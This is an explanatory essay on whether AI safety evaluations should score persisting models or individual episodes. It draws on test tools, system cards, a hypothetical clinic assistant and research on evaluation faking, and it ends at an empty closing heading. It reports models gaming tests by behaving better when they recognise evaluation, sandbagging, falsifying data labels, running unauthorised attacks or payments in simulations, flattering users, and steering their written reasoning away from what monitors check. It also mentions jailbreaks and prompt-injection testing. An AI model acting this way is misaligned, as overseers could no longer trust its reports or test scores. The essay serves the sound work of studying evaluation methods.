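# Whether AI safety evaluations should score persisting models or individual interaction episodes

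## What a safety evaluation observes and what it scores

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause harm, and how readily. Developers run these evaluations before they release a system, and government institutes and outside firms run them too. Some evaluations measure a *capability*, which is what a system can do when set up well for a task, such as breaking into a computer network. Others measure a *propensity*, which is how the system tends to behave across a stated range of situations, such as whether it deceives users when deception would get the task done.

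In its explainer on AI safety evaluations, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the fundamental question as "How safe is a given AI model?" This wording suggests that safety is a property of the model. Evaluators never observe that property directly. They observe what a system does on particular occasions, and it isn't obvious what they should then score. It could be the model, a single conversation, the product a customer uses, or a year of one customer's dealings with that product. The *unit of assessment* is whatever an evaluation attaches its score or verdict to.

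### From trained weights to an acting system

A language model consists mostly of its *weights*, billions of numbers set by training. One fixed set of trained weights is a *model version*. The model takes a stretch of text, called the *context*, and computes which fragment of text is likely to come next. The software then adds a fragment to the context and repeats the process. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so a model version by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Within a conversation, it can use earlier messages only because they are still in its context.

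Suppose a supplier is setting up an AI office assistant for a medical clinic. The supplier begins the context with a *system prompt*, standing instructions telling the model that it is the clinic's assistant and must not discuss one patient with another. The supplier also gives the model *tools*, such as a calendar. The model cannot open the calendar itself, but it can write a request in a format that a surrounding program recognises. The program opens the calendar and copies the contents into the context, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request. This program, called the *harness*, feeds the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and manages its context. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the harness as what enables a model to act as an agent, and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating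 the harness and model together.

The harness has to manage the context because its length is limited and long tasks overflow it. The harness can condense what has happened so far, or it can start afresh with a file that records the state of the work. The weights are the same either way, but Anthropic found in its earlier testing that condensing alone did not give Claude Sonnet 4.5 strong performance on long tasks, and that fresh starts became essential.

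In most products, the harness also handles *memory*. It saves notes from one session and puts some of them into the context of a later one. A system's *memory state* is the stored material it can draw on at a given moment, and this can grow every day while the model's weights stay the same.

A *configuration* is the combination of system prompt, tools, memory settings, filters and harness, and a *deployed system* is a model version with one configuration. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, similarly divides what it tests into a model, a harness and an environment, and treats safety as a property of the model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. The configuration measurably affects a model's output. For example, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that access to web search changes what a model produces. Some official programmes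 have already shifted to evaluating systems. The glossary for the ARIA evaluations run by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the object of study as an "application", meaning a system based on generative AI, rather than a bare model.

### One test run, from start to percentage

Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, is a convenient example because its parts are distinct. It uses three models: the *target*, which is being tested; the *auditor*, which simulates everyone and everything the target interacts with; and the *judge*, which does the scoring.

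Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes the procedure. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to test. In one example, a user shows the warning signs of a manic episode. The auditor plans a scenario from this instruction, then gives the target a system prompt (here just "You are a helpful assistant"), declares any tools the scenario needs, and sends an opening message in the user's voice. Together these form the starting state. The auditor makes up the tools' results, and no real code runs. The target replies, the auditor answers, and the exchange continues until it reaches a stopping point. The judge then reads the whole exchange and scores it. Anthropic illustrates the scoring with scales from 0 to 1 for concerning behaviour, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception.

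An *episode* is a single run from a set starting state to a stopping point. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of what was observed, said and done during the episode. Anthropic's guide calls the run a "trial" and the record a "transcript" or "trace". *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes test environments for AI systems that do research, where a full record contains every attempt with its parameters, the resources it used, any errors, and a snapshot of the workspace at the end.

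The snapshot matters because a trajectory can differ from its result. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent says at the end of its session that it has booked a flight, and the grader has to check the database to find out whether a reservation exists. An agent can also fail a test despite achieving a good result. In one booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in an airline's policy to get the user a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen, but it failed because the grading rules did not allow for that solution.

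A single verdict is weak evidence, because the same system may behave differently the next time it is given the same task. So evaluators run many tasks, often several times each, and combine the verdicts. The simplest way is to calculate a rate, so if the judge marks 6 of 200 episodes as deceptive, the rate is 3%. Other methods give very different results. If an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts and makes three independent attempts at a task, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. Anthropic's guide recommends the stricter measure where users need the agent to work every time, and the looser one where a single success is enough.

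NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance of an international network of government evaluation bodies, recommends choosing the summary statistic to suit the purpose of the test, with an average for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It also advises evaluators to keep the full logs, the model version and all the settings, since summary figures are insufficient on their own. This advice is sound because once an evaluator reduces 200 trajectories to "3%", nobody can tell from that number which episodes went wrong or whether they had anything in common.

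### Observed, scored, concluded

Evaluators always observe episodes, but they may score a single reply, a trajectory, a deployed system or a model version, and their conclusion may be about something else. In everyday talk about test results, people tend to confuse what was observed, what was scored and what the conclusion is about.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates the difference between what an evaluation observes, what it scores and what it concludes. OpenAI observed simulated runs of more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It scored them by counting flags for more serious misaligned behaviour, and Astra drew roughly half as many as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Drawing on other tests as well, OpenAI concluded that Astra "is better aligned" than Sol. This conclusion is about the two models and doesn't mention the tasks, Codex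 or the simulation.

That step may well be justified, but it depends on the premise that if the test conditions are constant, any difference between two systems' responses must come from the systems themselves. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 evaluation papers, states this premise when it describes the benchmarking tradition, in which it places 57% of those papers. Constant conditions support a comparison under those conditions, but the ranking may not hold if the tools, users or memory change, or once the test ends. NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation, and OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its own results.

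The survey by Burden and colleagues also separates reports of an observation ("system X scored 60% on this test") from claims about a *construct*, an underlying trait that would explain the score ("system X is weak at arithmetic"). Calling a system "better aligned" is a claim about a construct. CSET notes a different gap, which is that most safety metrics are proxies for the risk itself. For example, evaluators don't test for biological risk by carrying out a biological attack.

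Evaluators differ in how much of the test setting they include in their conclusions. On 28 September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a finding about supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. It reported that "in simulations" Astra attempts these attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI also draws a conclusion about the model, but it states the setting in which it observed the behaviour. Petri's judge scores transcripts rather than models, but Anthropic then uses the scores to compare each new Claude model with others, as it has done in every alignment assessment since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

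The sample size depends on whether an evaluation scores runs or models. In one exercise, AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, for a total of 122 runs. The sample size is 122 when measuring how often a run goes wrong, but seven when measuring how many models ever go wrong.

### Things that persist and processes that unfold

The disagreement over units reflects an old philosophical distinction between objects and events. In the standard version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002), objects such as stones and chairs exist and are wholly present at every moment of their existence, while events such as weddings and explosions happen and have different parts, or stages, at different times. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a speech. The whole speaker is present throughout, but only the current word of the speech is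 present at any instant.

David Lewis gave the distinction its usual vocabulary in 1986, in a passage that the course text *Identity Over Time* quotes. Something *persists* if it exists at various times, however that comes about. It *endures* if it persists by being wholly present at more than one time, and *perdures* if it persists by having different temporal parts at different times. Philosophers disagree about whether ordinary objects endure or perdure. Some hold that a banana has temporal parts just as a birthday party does, with an unripe part on Monday and an overripe part on Friday. There is much less disagreement about events and processes, such as the party. *Temporal Parts* (2004), in the Stanford encyclopedia, reports that most sides accept that these have temporal parts, although a minority hold that a process, like an enduring object, is wholly present while it lasts.

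A model version looks like an object, since the same weights are fully present on Monday and on Friday, though unlike most objects it can be in thousands of conversations at once. An episode looks like a process, with a beginning and an end and no moment that contains all of it. People already assess both kinds of thing. A driving test observes perhaps forty minutes of driving, and the licence goes to the driver. A crash investigation reconstructs a few seconds, and its findings concern the crash. Evaluators of AI systems don't have to settle the metaphysics either, but they do have to decide whether they are scoring the model or the episode.

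People also identify things and processes in relation to each other. The encyclopedia's entry on events cites P. F. Strawson's 1959 argument that people could not re-identify anything in a world of pure events, because doing so requires a stable frame of objects. Similarly, to group a hundred episodes into one series, someone has to say what links them. An *interaction history* is a series of episodes that share a user, a memory or an environment. A *persisting agent* is whatever people treat as the same actor across episodes, whether that is the weights, a persona (the character the model presents to users) or a deployed system with its memory. Theories of AI identity differ on which it should be.

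### Fifty clinics

The difference can be counted in a hypothetical case where a supplier provides one model version as an office assistant to 50 medical clinics. The clinics all use the same system prompt, tools and harness, but each has its own memory, which starts empty and fills with notes on its patients, staff and habits. The notes are never shared between clinics. Each clinic holds 100 sessions with the assistant.

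This gives one model version, 50 interaction histories, and 5,000 episodes. A reviewer reads all 5,000 trajectories and finds a privacy violation in 50 of them, such as the assistant telling one patient about another's appointment. The violation rate is 1% of episodes. Here are two ways those 50 violations could be distributed across the histories.

| | One violation in every clinic | All 50 violations in one clinic |
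|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 50 of 5,000 (1%) |
| Clinics affected | 50 of 50 (100%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Rate within an affected clinic | 1 of 100 sessions (1%) | 50 of 100 sessions (50%) |

The top row alone cannot distinguish the two situations. In one, every clinic has a breach to report to a patient. In the other, 49 clinics have nothing to report and the last has an assistant that leaks in half its sessions. One leak in every clinic suggests a cause that all the clinics share, such as the weights or the system prompt, while 50 leaks in one clinic suggest a cause specific to that clinic, most likely the assistant's memory. The counts alone do not prove either diagnosis. The two patterns also differ in how well 5,000 episodes support a forecast for a fifty-first clinic.

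The reviewer's figures are correct, and a more careful reading of the trajectories would not change them. The open question is which figure is the safety score, and what it is a score of. One position is that the score belongs to the persisting model or agent, and the episodes are samples of how it behaves. Another is that the score belongs to the interaction as it unfolds. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) takes this position for systems whose earlier actions affect what they encounter next. A third position, represented by *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), is that the unit has to match the claim or decision the score will support, so one set of episodes can properly yield several scores.

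## The case for scoring the model

People who want to attach the safety score to the model accept that evaluators only ever see episodes. Their argument is that episodes matter for what they reveal about the model, and it has four premises:

1. Developers train weights, release them, copy them and withdraw them, so the weights are what a safety decision can act on.
2. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a fault in one copy is probably a fault in every copy.
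3. A model has a dangerous capability if some episode could reach the harmful result, and no average over episodes expresses this.
4. A model can have a harmful disposition that hasn't appeared in any tested episode.

All of these are plausible, but evaluators still have to infer capabilities and dispositions from behaviour in tests, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

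### One set of weights in many places

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's precautions included encrypting Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, tightening access to them, and requiring new alignment tests before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. Encrypting the checkpoints makes sense only if the weights themselves are dangerous, since a thief who copied them could use them with any system prompt and tools.

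Retraining has an equally wide effect, because a developer who trains a fault out of the weights fixes it wherever the new weights run. If the supplier of the clinic assistant instead deletes a bad note from one clinic's memory, the fix reaches only that clinic. The EU's AI Act also places some of its duties on the providers of models.

Developers can also act on configurations. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and to give everyone else the model with tighter restrictions. So the first premise shows that the weights are a very useful place to intervene, but it doesn't show that they are the only one.

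The second premise is about how failures cluster. Suppose each of the 50 clinics has a 2% chance of a serious privacy leak in a given week, so the supplier should expect an average of one leak a week. If the leaks are independent, there will usually be zero, one or two, and the chance of all 50 clinics leaking in the same week is negligible. Now suppose every leak comes from one flaw in the weights, triggered by a new version of a referral form that reaches all the clinics on the same day. The average is still one leak a week, but there is now a 98% chance of no leaks and a 2% chance of 50.

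Statisticians express this with a correlation ρ between leaks at any two clinics. For n clinics that each leak with probability p, the variance of the number of leaks is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The standard deviation here is about 1 with no correlation and 7 with perfect correlation. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance nearly six times as large as it would be with none. Fifty copies of one model lack the protection that 50 human receptionists would provide by making different mistakes on different days.

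Real copies fall between these extremes. They see different patients and different notes, and a model picks its words with some randomness, so shared weights produce shared failures mainly when the copies meet similar inputs. Attackers can supply similar inputs on purpose. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, and one that works on one copy will probably work on others in the same configuration. OpenAI retests its new models against every jailbreak found in its earlier rounds of testing, which makes sense if a jailbreak exploits something in the model and not just the chance details of one conversation.

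### Capability as the best episode anyone can reach

Capability and propensity evaluations both lead to conclusions about the model, but by different routes.

A model's chance of succeeding in one attempt at a harmful task can vary with the configuration it runs in. An average score weights each configuration's success rate by how often people use it, while a capability claim is about the highest success rate among the configurations that somebody could realistically build. If 999 in every 1,000 attempts happen in a configuration where the model always refuses, and the other happens in one where it succeeds half the time, the average success rate is 0.05% and the capability is 50%.

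Attackers can also try again. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, 3,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Someone who needs a single working exploit can ignore the failures and reuse the success. Some safety scores already account for repeated attempts. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, tested whether instructions hidden in untrusted content could redirect Astra. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

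Capability evaluators therefore look for the setup in which the model performs best. *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods (Grey and Segerie, 2025), lists the usual techniques, which include giving the model better tools, sampling many answers and keeping the best, and fine-tuning, which means training the weights a little further. When Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, it used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. A single success shows that the model has the capability. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the evaluators may have missed a better prompt or the model may have *sandbagged*, meaning that it deliberately underperformed. Grey and Segerie conclude that evaluations can confirm a capability but can never definitively prove its absence.

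A propensity evaluation measures a rate, so it needs a sample of situations that resembles the ones people care about. To attribute the rate to the model, evaluators either remove the configuration or hold it constant. OpenAI ran many of Astra's safety tests without the surrounding safeguards to check the model's "underlying behavior". In one set of simulated office tasks, Astra caused an unintended harm, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of runs, against 18.8% for Sol. When OpenAI added instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. Astra did better in both configurations, which is some evidence that the difference comes from the weights, although the gap was much smaller with the added instructions.

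Open weights strengthen the case for scoring the model. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet controls much of the configuration, and can add filters and close suspicious accounts. Once it publishes the weights, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3, whoever downloads them chooses the system prompt, the tools and the harness, and can leave out the filters or fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The developer can't take the weights back if it later finds a problem.

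When a developer publishes a model's weights, a score for the developer's own product covers only one of many possible configurations, and probably one of the safer ones. These configurations share only the weights, so the developer has to judge before release what people could do with them. Strictly, fine-tuning produces a new model version, so the developer has to consider both the published weights and whatever people can cheaply turn them into.

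### Two verdicts from September 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find and build working *zero-day* exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
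- It can devise and carry out novel cyberattacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On the second test, Astra succeeded in running its own code far more often than Sol did, and it found and used two zero-days.

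Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the *sandbox*, the sealed-off area where web pages run, and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

OpenAI attached the verdict to the model, although it notes that the benchmark results reflect Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the default version. This is the right way to measure what the model can do, because a permissive configuration comes closer to the best reachable episode. The result does not show what an ordinary customer will encounter.

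In the same announcement, OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release. That judgement is about a deployed system and rests on different evidence. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. A higher refusal rate would support the decision to release Astra, but it would not move the model back below the Critical threshold.

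The capability verdict is probably weakest on the word "many" in the zero-day condition. OpenAI describes successes against one browser, one operating system and a set of flaws in one browser engine. It is reasonable to expect that such a model could break into other hardened systems, but this means generalising about Astra from a few impressive episodes.

Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to establish because it is partly negative. In its *System Card* (22 September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to making novel ones. The evidence on CB-2 is largely a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, from which Opus 5.5 differed only modestly across Anthropic's evaluations. Opus 5.5 also failed to improve on several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic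 to rule out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reasons that these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

OpenAI could establish a capability by demonstrating it, but Anthropic's finding on CB-2 covers every episode that a skilled team could reach with Opus 5.5, including those nobody has tried. The comparison with Mythos 5.1 saves work, but the verdict on Opus 5.5 may well miss anything that the tests of Mythos 5.1 missed. "Treats as" is a fitting phrase because it describes a decision about precautions. Anthropic made another decision about the deployed system when it released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

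Some of the card's other conclusions are about different things. Anthropic bases its view of Opus 5.5's ability to automate AI research partly on internal measures of the whole company's work, which show no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. On misalignment, Anthropic keeps its earlier assessment that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe. Before that, it had rated the risk as very low, and it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about a few episodes in which models behaved badly in cybersecurity evaluations.

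### Dispositions that no test has triggered

The fourth premise is that models have dispositions, and that some of them may be harmful. A *disposition* is a way that something would behave under certain conditions, and it can exist for years without showing. For example, a sugar cube is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.

The clinic assistant's weights might contain a fault that makes it send out a patient's file whenever a message includes a certain phrase. If none of the 5,000 sessions includes the phrase, the trajectories could be identical to those of a model without the fault, and another 50,000 sessions without the phrase wouldn't reveal it. The two models still differ in a way that matters for safety. Somebody who wants to score only interactions could say that the faulty model would do badly in other possible interactions, but a claim about what the model would do is a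 claim about its dispositions.

One could reply that the fault belongs to the deployed system, because the supplier can make the assistant safe by adding a filter that removes the phrase, without changing the weights. That seems right for the clinics. But the fault returns when someone runs the same weights without the filter, which suggests that it also belongs partly to the weights.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes hidden dispositions seriously. It distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment from *context-dependent* misalignment. Anthropic argues that severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in the models covered, and that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low.

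Anthropic's argument about pervasive misalignment draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the covered models, and its alignment assessment. Much of this is evidence about how training shapes models. It can be relevant to behaviour that no test has triggered, and it is relevant to the weights because training produced them. However, Anthropic lists as a limitation that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

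### When a model recognises the test

All of this would be manageable if models behaved in tests as they do elsewhere. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined whether they do in a controlled study, *Evaluation Faking*. They gave 17 models 313 forbidden requests, with a role-play trick added to get past refusals. Across eight setups, they kept the requests the same and changed only the surrounding information. They measured the *safety rate*, the proportion of responses that were safe.

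In the simplest setup, the models got no information about being evaluated. In another, the system prompt told them they were being formally evaluated and gave the evaluation's theme, metrics and possible consequences. All the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and a separate model read this reasoning to judge whether they had recognised an evaluation. The judge was 95% accurate on 400 held-out samples.

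| Model | Safety rate with no information (evaluation recognised) | Safety rate when told of the evaluation (evaluation recognised) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% (3%) | 100% (94%) |
| Mistral Large | 3% (0%) | 78% (74%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% (6%) | 34% (80%) |
| QwQ-32B | 9% (12%) | 40% (43%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5% (0%) | 5% (0%) |

An evaluator who tested DeepSeek-V3 only after telling it that it was being tested would have found it perfectly safe, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe when it wasn't told. The smallest models hardly changed. These models are old now, but the study shows that the same weights can produce very different scores depending on whether the test looks like a test.

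But the announcement also told the models what the evaluators were looking for, and that alone might make a model more careful. In a milder setup, the models got general background on safety evaluations and a prompt to consider whether they were being assessed. QwQ-32B recognised the evaluation in 48% of cases, and its safety rate rose from 9% to 43%. DeepSeek-R1 recognised it in 55% of cases, but its safety rate rose only from 1% to 2%. So recognising a test doesn't always lead to better behaviour, and evaluators can't work out how far off their results are by counting how often a model recognises tests.

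Newer models mention evaluations in their reasoning quite often. In the simulated coding tasks behind OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol, Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of trajectories and Sol in 2.8%. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. The awareness that OpenAI could see therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that the models didn't write down might.

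Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much higher rates in its own tests, where Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Despite this difference, Apollo, which had three days for its testing, doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour to be substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

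Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated cyber challenges, Astra carried out attacks outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, these runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI is running further experiments because it doesn't yet know whether that is the case.

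### Does this sink the argument?

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the inference from episodes to the model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test episodes, behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it recognises half the tests, it must misbehave in 2% of the others, and 2% is the rate to expect in deployment if the tests are otherwise realistic. If it recognises 95% of them, the expected rate is 20%. In general, the expected rate is the observed rate divided by 1 − a, where a is the proportion of tests that the model recognises. If the model recognises every test, it gets a perfect score however often it misbehaves in deployment.

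Evaluators don't know how often a model recognises that it is being tested. They can count the cases where it mentions the test in its reasoning, but it can recognise a test without mentioning it. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic said that an earlier model could often tell evaluations from real use without saying so. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that this had not yet distorted the results much, but expects later models to get better at spotting tests and to mention them less. OpenAI suggests that evaluators can treat a test where a model reasons about how it will be graded much like one whose questions were in the training data.

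The worry about evaluation awareness is itself a worry about the model, even though it could reasonably lead someone to conclude that evaluators should stop making claims about models and report only what happened under stated conditions. Fan and colleagues define evaluation faking as a system changing its own behaviour when it recognises an evaluation. That requires something that is present both in the test and outside it, and that responds differently to the two. A tendency to behave well only in tests is a hidden disposition of the kind the fourth premise describes. If that is right, evaluation awareness damages one source of evidence about the model but does not remove the reason for wanting to know about the model.

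It is also a reason to look for evidence inside the model. Grey and Segerie describe several ways of doing this, including *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Researchers have used them to find features related to deception and sycophancy. Fan and colleagues report internal signals that correlate strongly with evaluation faking. Such a signal might reveal that a model has recognised a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention the test.

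Reading a model's written reasoning is not a substitute, because the model can increasingly control what it writes there. OpenAI tested whether models would follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. At comparable lengths of reasoning, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by a window, and it still gave the correct answer. OpenAI concludes that evaluators need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the model's reasoning, and is investigating methods based on *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally.

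These methods also have a sampling problem. Researchers can inspect the weights at any time, but activations exist only while the model is processing a particular input, so a feature for a rare kind of betrayal may stay inactive in every test, just as the behaviour may never appear. Researchers also have to check what a feature means against what the model does when the feature is active. Grey and Segerie see internal and behavioural techniques as complementary for similar reasons. Passing both kinds of test is better evidence than passing either alone, but evaluators still have to choose which situations to test the model in.

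## The case for scoring the interaction

A model's score depends on which test situations evaluators choose. That is a nuisance for anyone who wants to score the model itself, but others think the situation is part of what evaluators should score.

The argument for scoring the interaction is that harm is an event that happens to somebody at some time, and the user and the environment contribute to it along with the model. Some harms also build up over many exchanges, each of which a careful reviewer would pass. On this view, a safety score should belong to the interaction because that is where harm occurs.

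Harm is an event. Medical records leak when one clinic's assistant answers one caller, not while the model's weights sit on an encrypted disk, and the report of the leak names a time and a patient. Evaluators can still sensibly score a model before it has hurt anyone, just as a fire inspector can call a building dangerous before it burns. But the inspector needs to know how people use the building, because stored paint is a bigger hazard next to a welding shop, and evaluators likewise need to know about a model's surroundings to forecast harm.

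Evidence suggests that users and models produce harm jointly. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares how models respond to users who are distressed and to users who are also deluded. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened to protect the user more often when delusion was present, while OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-8B did so less often. In one condition, OLMo-3-7B's average intervention rate was 8.3% with delusion and 37.2% with distress alone. The effect of a user's delusion therefore varies by model, and a model's safety record depends on who uses it.

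### Harms that no single reply contains

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes *interaction harms*, which develop through sustained or repeated use of an AI system, such as unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, social manipulation, and relying on a system so much that one's own judgement suffers. The behaviour behind these harms can be *compositional*, when each reply looks benign but the harm comes from repetition, or *emergent*, when it appears only after several turns.

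Suppose a user describes 20 quarrels with friends and family to an assistant, and a fair listener would take the user's side in about half. Each time, the assistant says the user was right. A reviewer may find any one of these replies defensible, since the assistant had only the user's account. But a fair listener would side with the user all 20 times only about once in a million (0.5²⁰), so the series shows that the assistant isn't weighing the quarrels.

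Ibrahim and colleagues argue that most existing safety tests are static, meaning that they score the reply to a single prompt. They also argue that multi-turn tests reveal little about ordinary use, because the testers usually play attackers.

The tests also assume that all users are alike. People differ in what they know and how they feel, and models adapt to them, so which model is safer can depend on who uses it. Suppose model A causes harm in 2% of conversations with most users and 10% with vulnerable users, while model B's rates are 1% and 30%. If 1% of users are vulnerable, B looks safer, with an overall rate of 1.3% against A's 2.1%. If 10% are vulnerable, as might happen in a companionship app, A is safer, with 2.8% against B's 3.9%.

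The remaining criticism is that tests measure what a model writes but not how it affects people. A reviewer can classify a reply as manipulative without learning whether it changed anybody's mind. This criticism is more fundamental than the complaint about single replies. If the harm is a change in the user, even a complete transcript doesn't contain it, so evaluators have to measure the user.

Ibrahim and colleagues do think, however, that evaluators can use a behaviour as a quick static test once experiments on people have linked it to an effect. If researchers have shown that a certain kind of flattery makes people dependent, an evaluator can count instances of it in single replies and needn't follow every new model's users for a month.

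### What counts as evidence

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, published in May 2026, gives the position a formal definition. An evaluation is a procedure E that takes evidence from a set X and returns a judgment from a set Y:

E: X → Y

X contains everything the evaluator will accept as evidence, and Y contains the possible verdicts, such as scores, rankings or pass/fail decisions. In a traditional benchmark, X consists of final answers, and E compares each answer with a reference or marking scheme. In an interactive evaluation, X includes whole trajectories, with their tool calls, state changes, user replies, costs and outcomes. E may then assess whether the system finished the task, whether it noticed and repaired its own mistakes, and what risks it took.

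For example, a patient asks a clinic's assistant to move her Tuesday appointment to Thursday. Here are two ways the assistant could do it.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds a free slot on Thursday | Cancels the Tuesday appointment |
| 2 | Books the slot | Opens the medical records of everyone booked on Thursday |
| 3 | Cancels the Tuesday appointment | Finds the same free slot and books it |
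| 4 | Texts the patient to confirm | Texts the patient to confirm |

Both runs end with the same calendar and the same text message. If X contains only the final state, then X is identical for the two runs. Because E is a function of X, it must return the same verdict for both, however clever the grader is.

The risks are different, though. Suppose Thursday is full 10% of the time, and 2% of the time another caller takes the freed Tuesday slot before the assistant can restore it. If these are independent, the order of steps in run B leaves 2 patients in every 1,000 with no appointment. The order in run A never does, because the assistant cancels nothing until it has booked the new slot. Run B also exposes other patients' records every time, even when the patient ends up with an appointment.

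Someone who scores models could reply that cancelling first is a habit of the model or the deployed system. That may be true, but to find the habit an evaluator has to score the steps, not just record them. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* surveyed existing benchmarks and found that many collect full trajectories but score only whether the task succeeded. It recommends reporting the outcome, the process and the risk separately.

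The definition also excludes some things that look interactive, because it requires that what the system encounters next depend partly on what it did earlier, and that this dependence matter to the evaluation. A dialogue of 30 user messages written in advance doesn't qualify. If the tenth message is "Thanks, that's a relief", the model receives it even if its ninth reply gave terrible advice. The scripted user never acts on the advice, objects to it or gives up. Such a test shows how a model handles a long stretch of text, but not where its own replies would have led. Private reasoning and tool calls that only perform a hidden calculation don't qualify either. A short task with one tool call can qualify if the result changes what happens next.

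The obvious objection to interactive testing is that it takes a lot of resources. A test may need an environment that keeps its state, a person or program to play the user, many repeated runs, and someone to judge the long records. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* accepts this and recommends such tests only when the evaluator's claim is partly about the interaction. If the claim is only that a system can finish a task, checking the final result is enough.

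Poor repeatability is harder to deal with. Small changes to the number of retries, the starting state or the software version can change how a run unfolds. The proposed remedy is to publish the full protocol and report how much results vary across users, environments and random seeds. This lets other evaluators rerun the test, but it doesn't make the result less sensitive to the protocol. Defenders of interaction scores can accept that sensitivity because they consider the situation part of what they score. It is a much bigger problem for anyone comparing two models that different teams have tested.

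### Reading the transcripts

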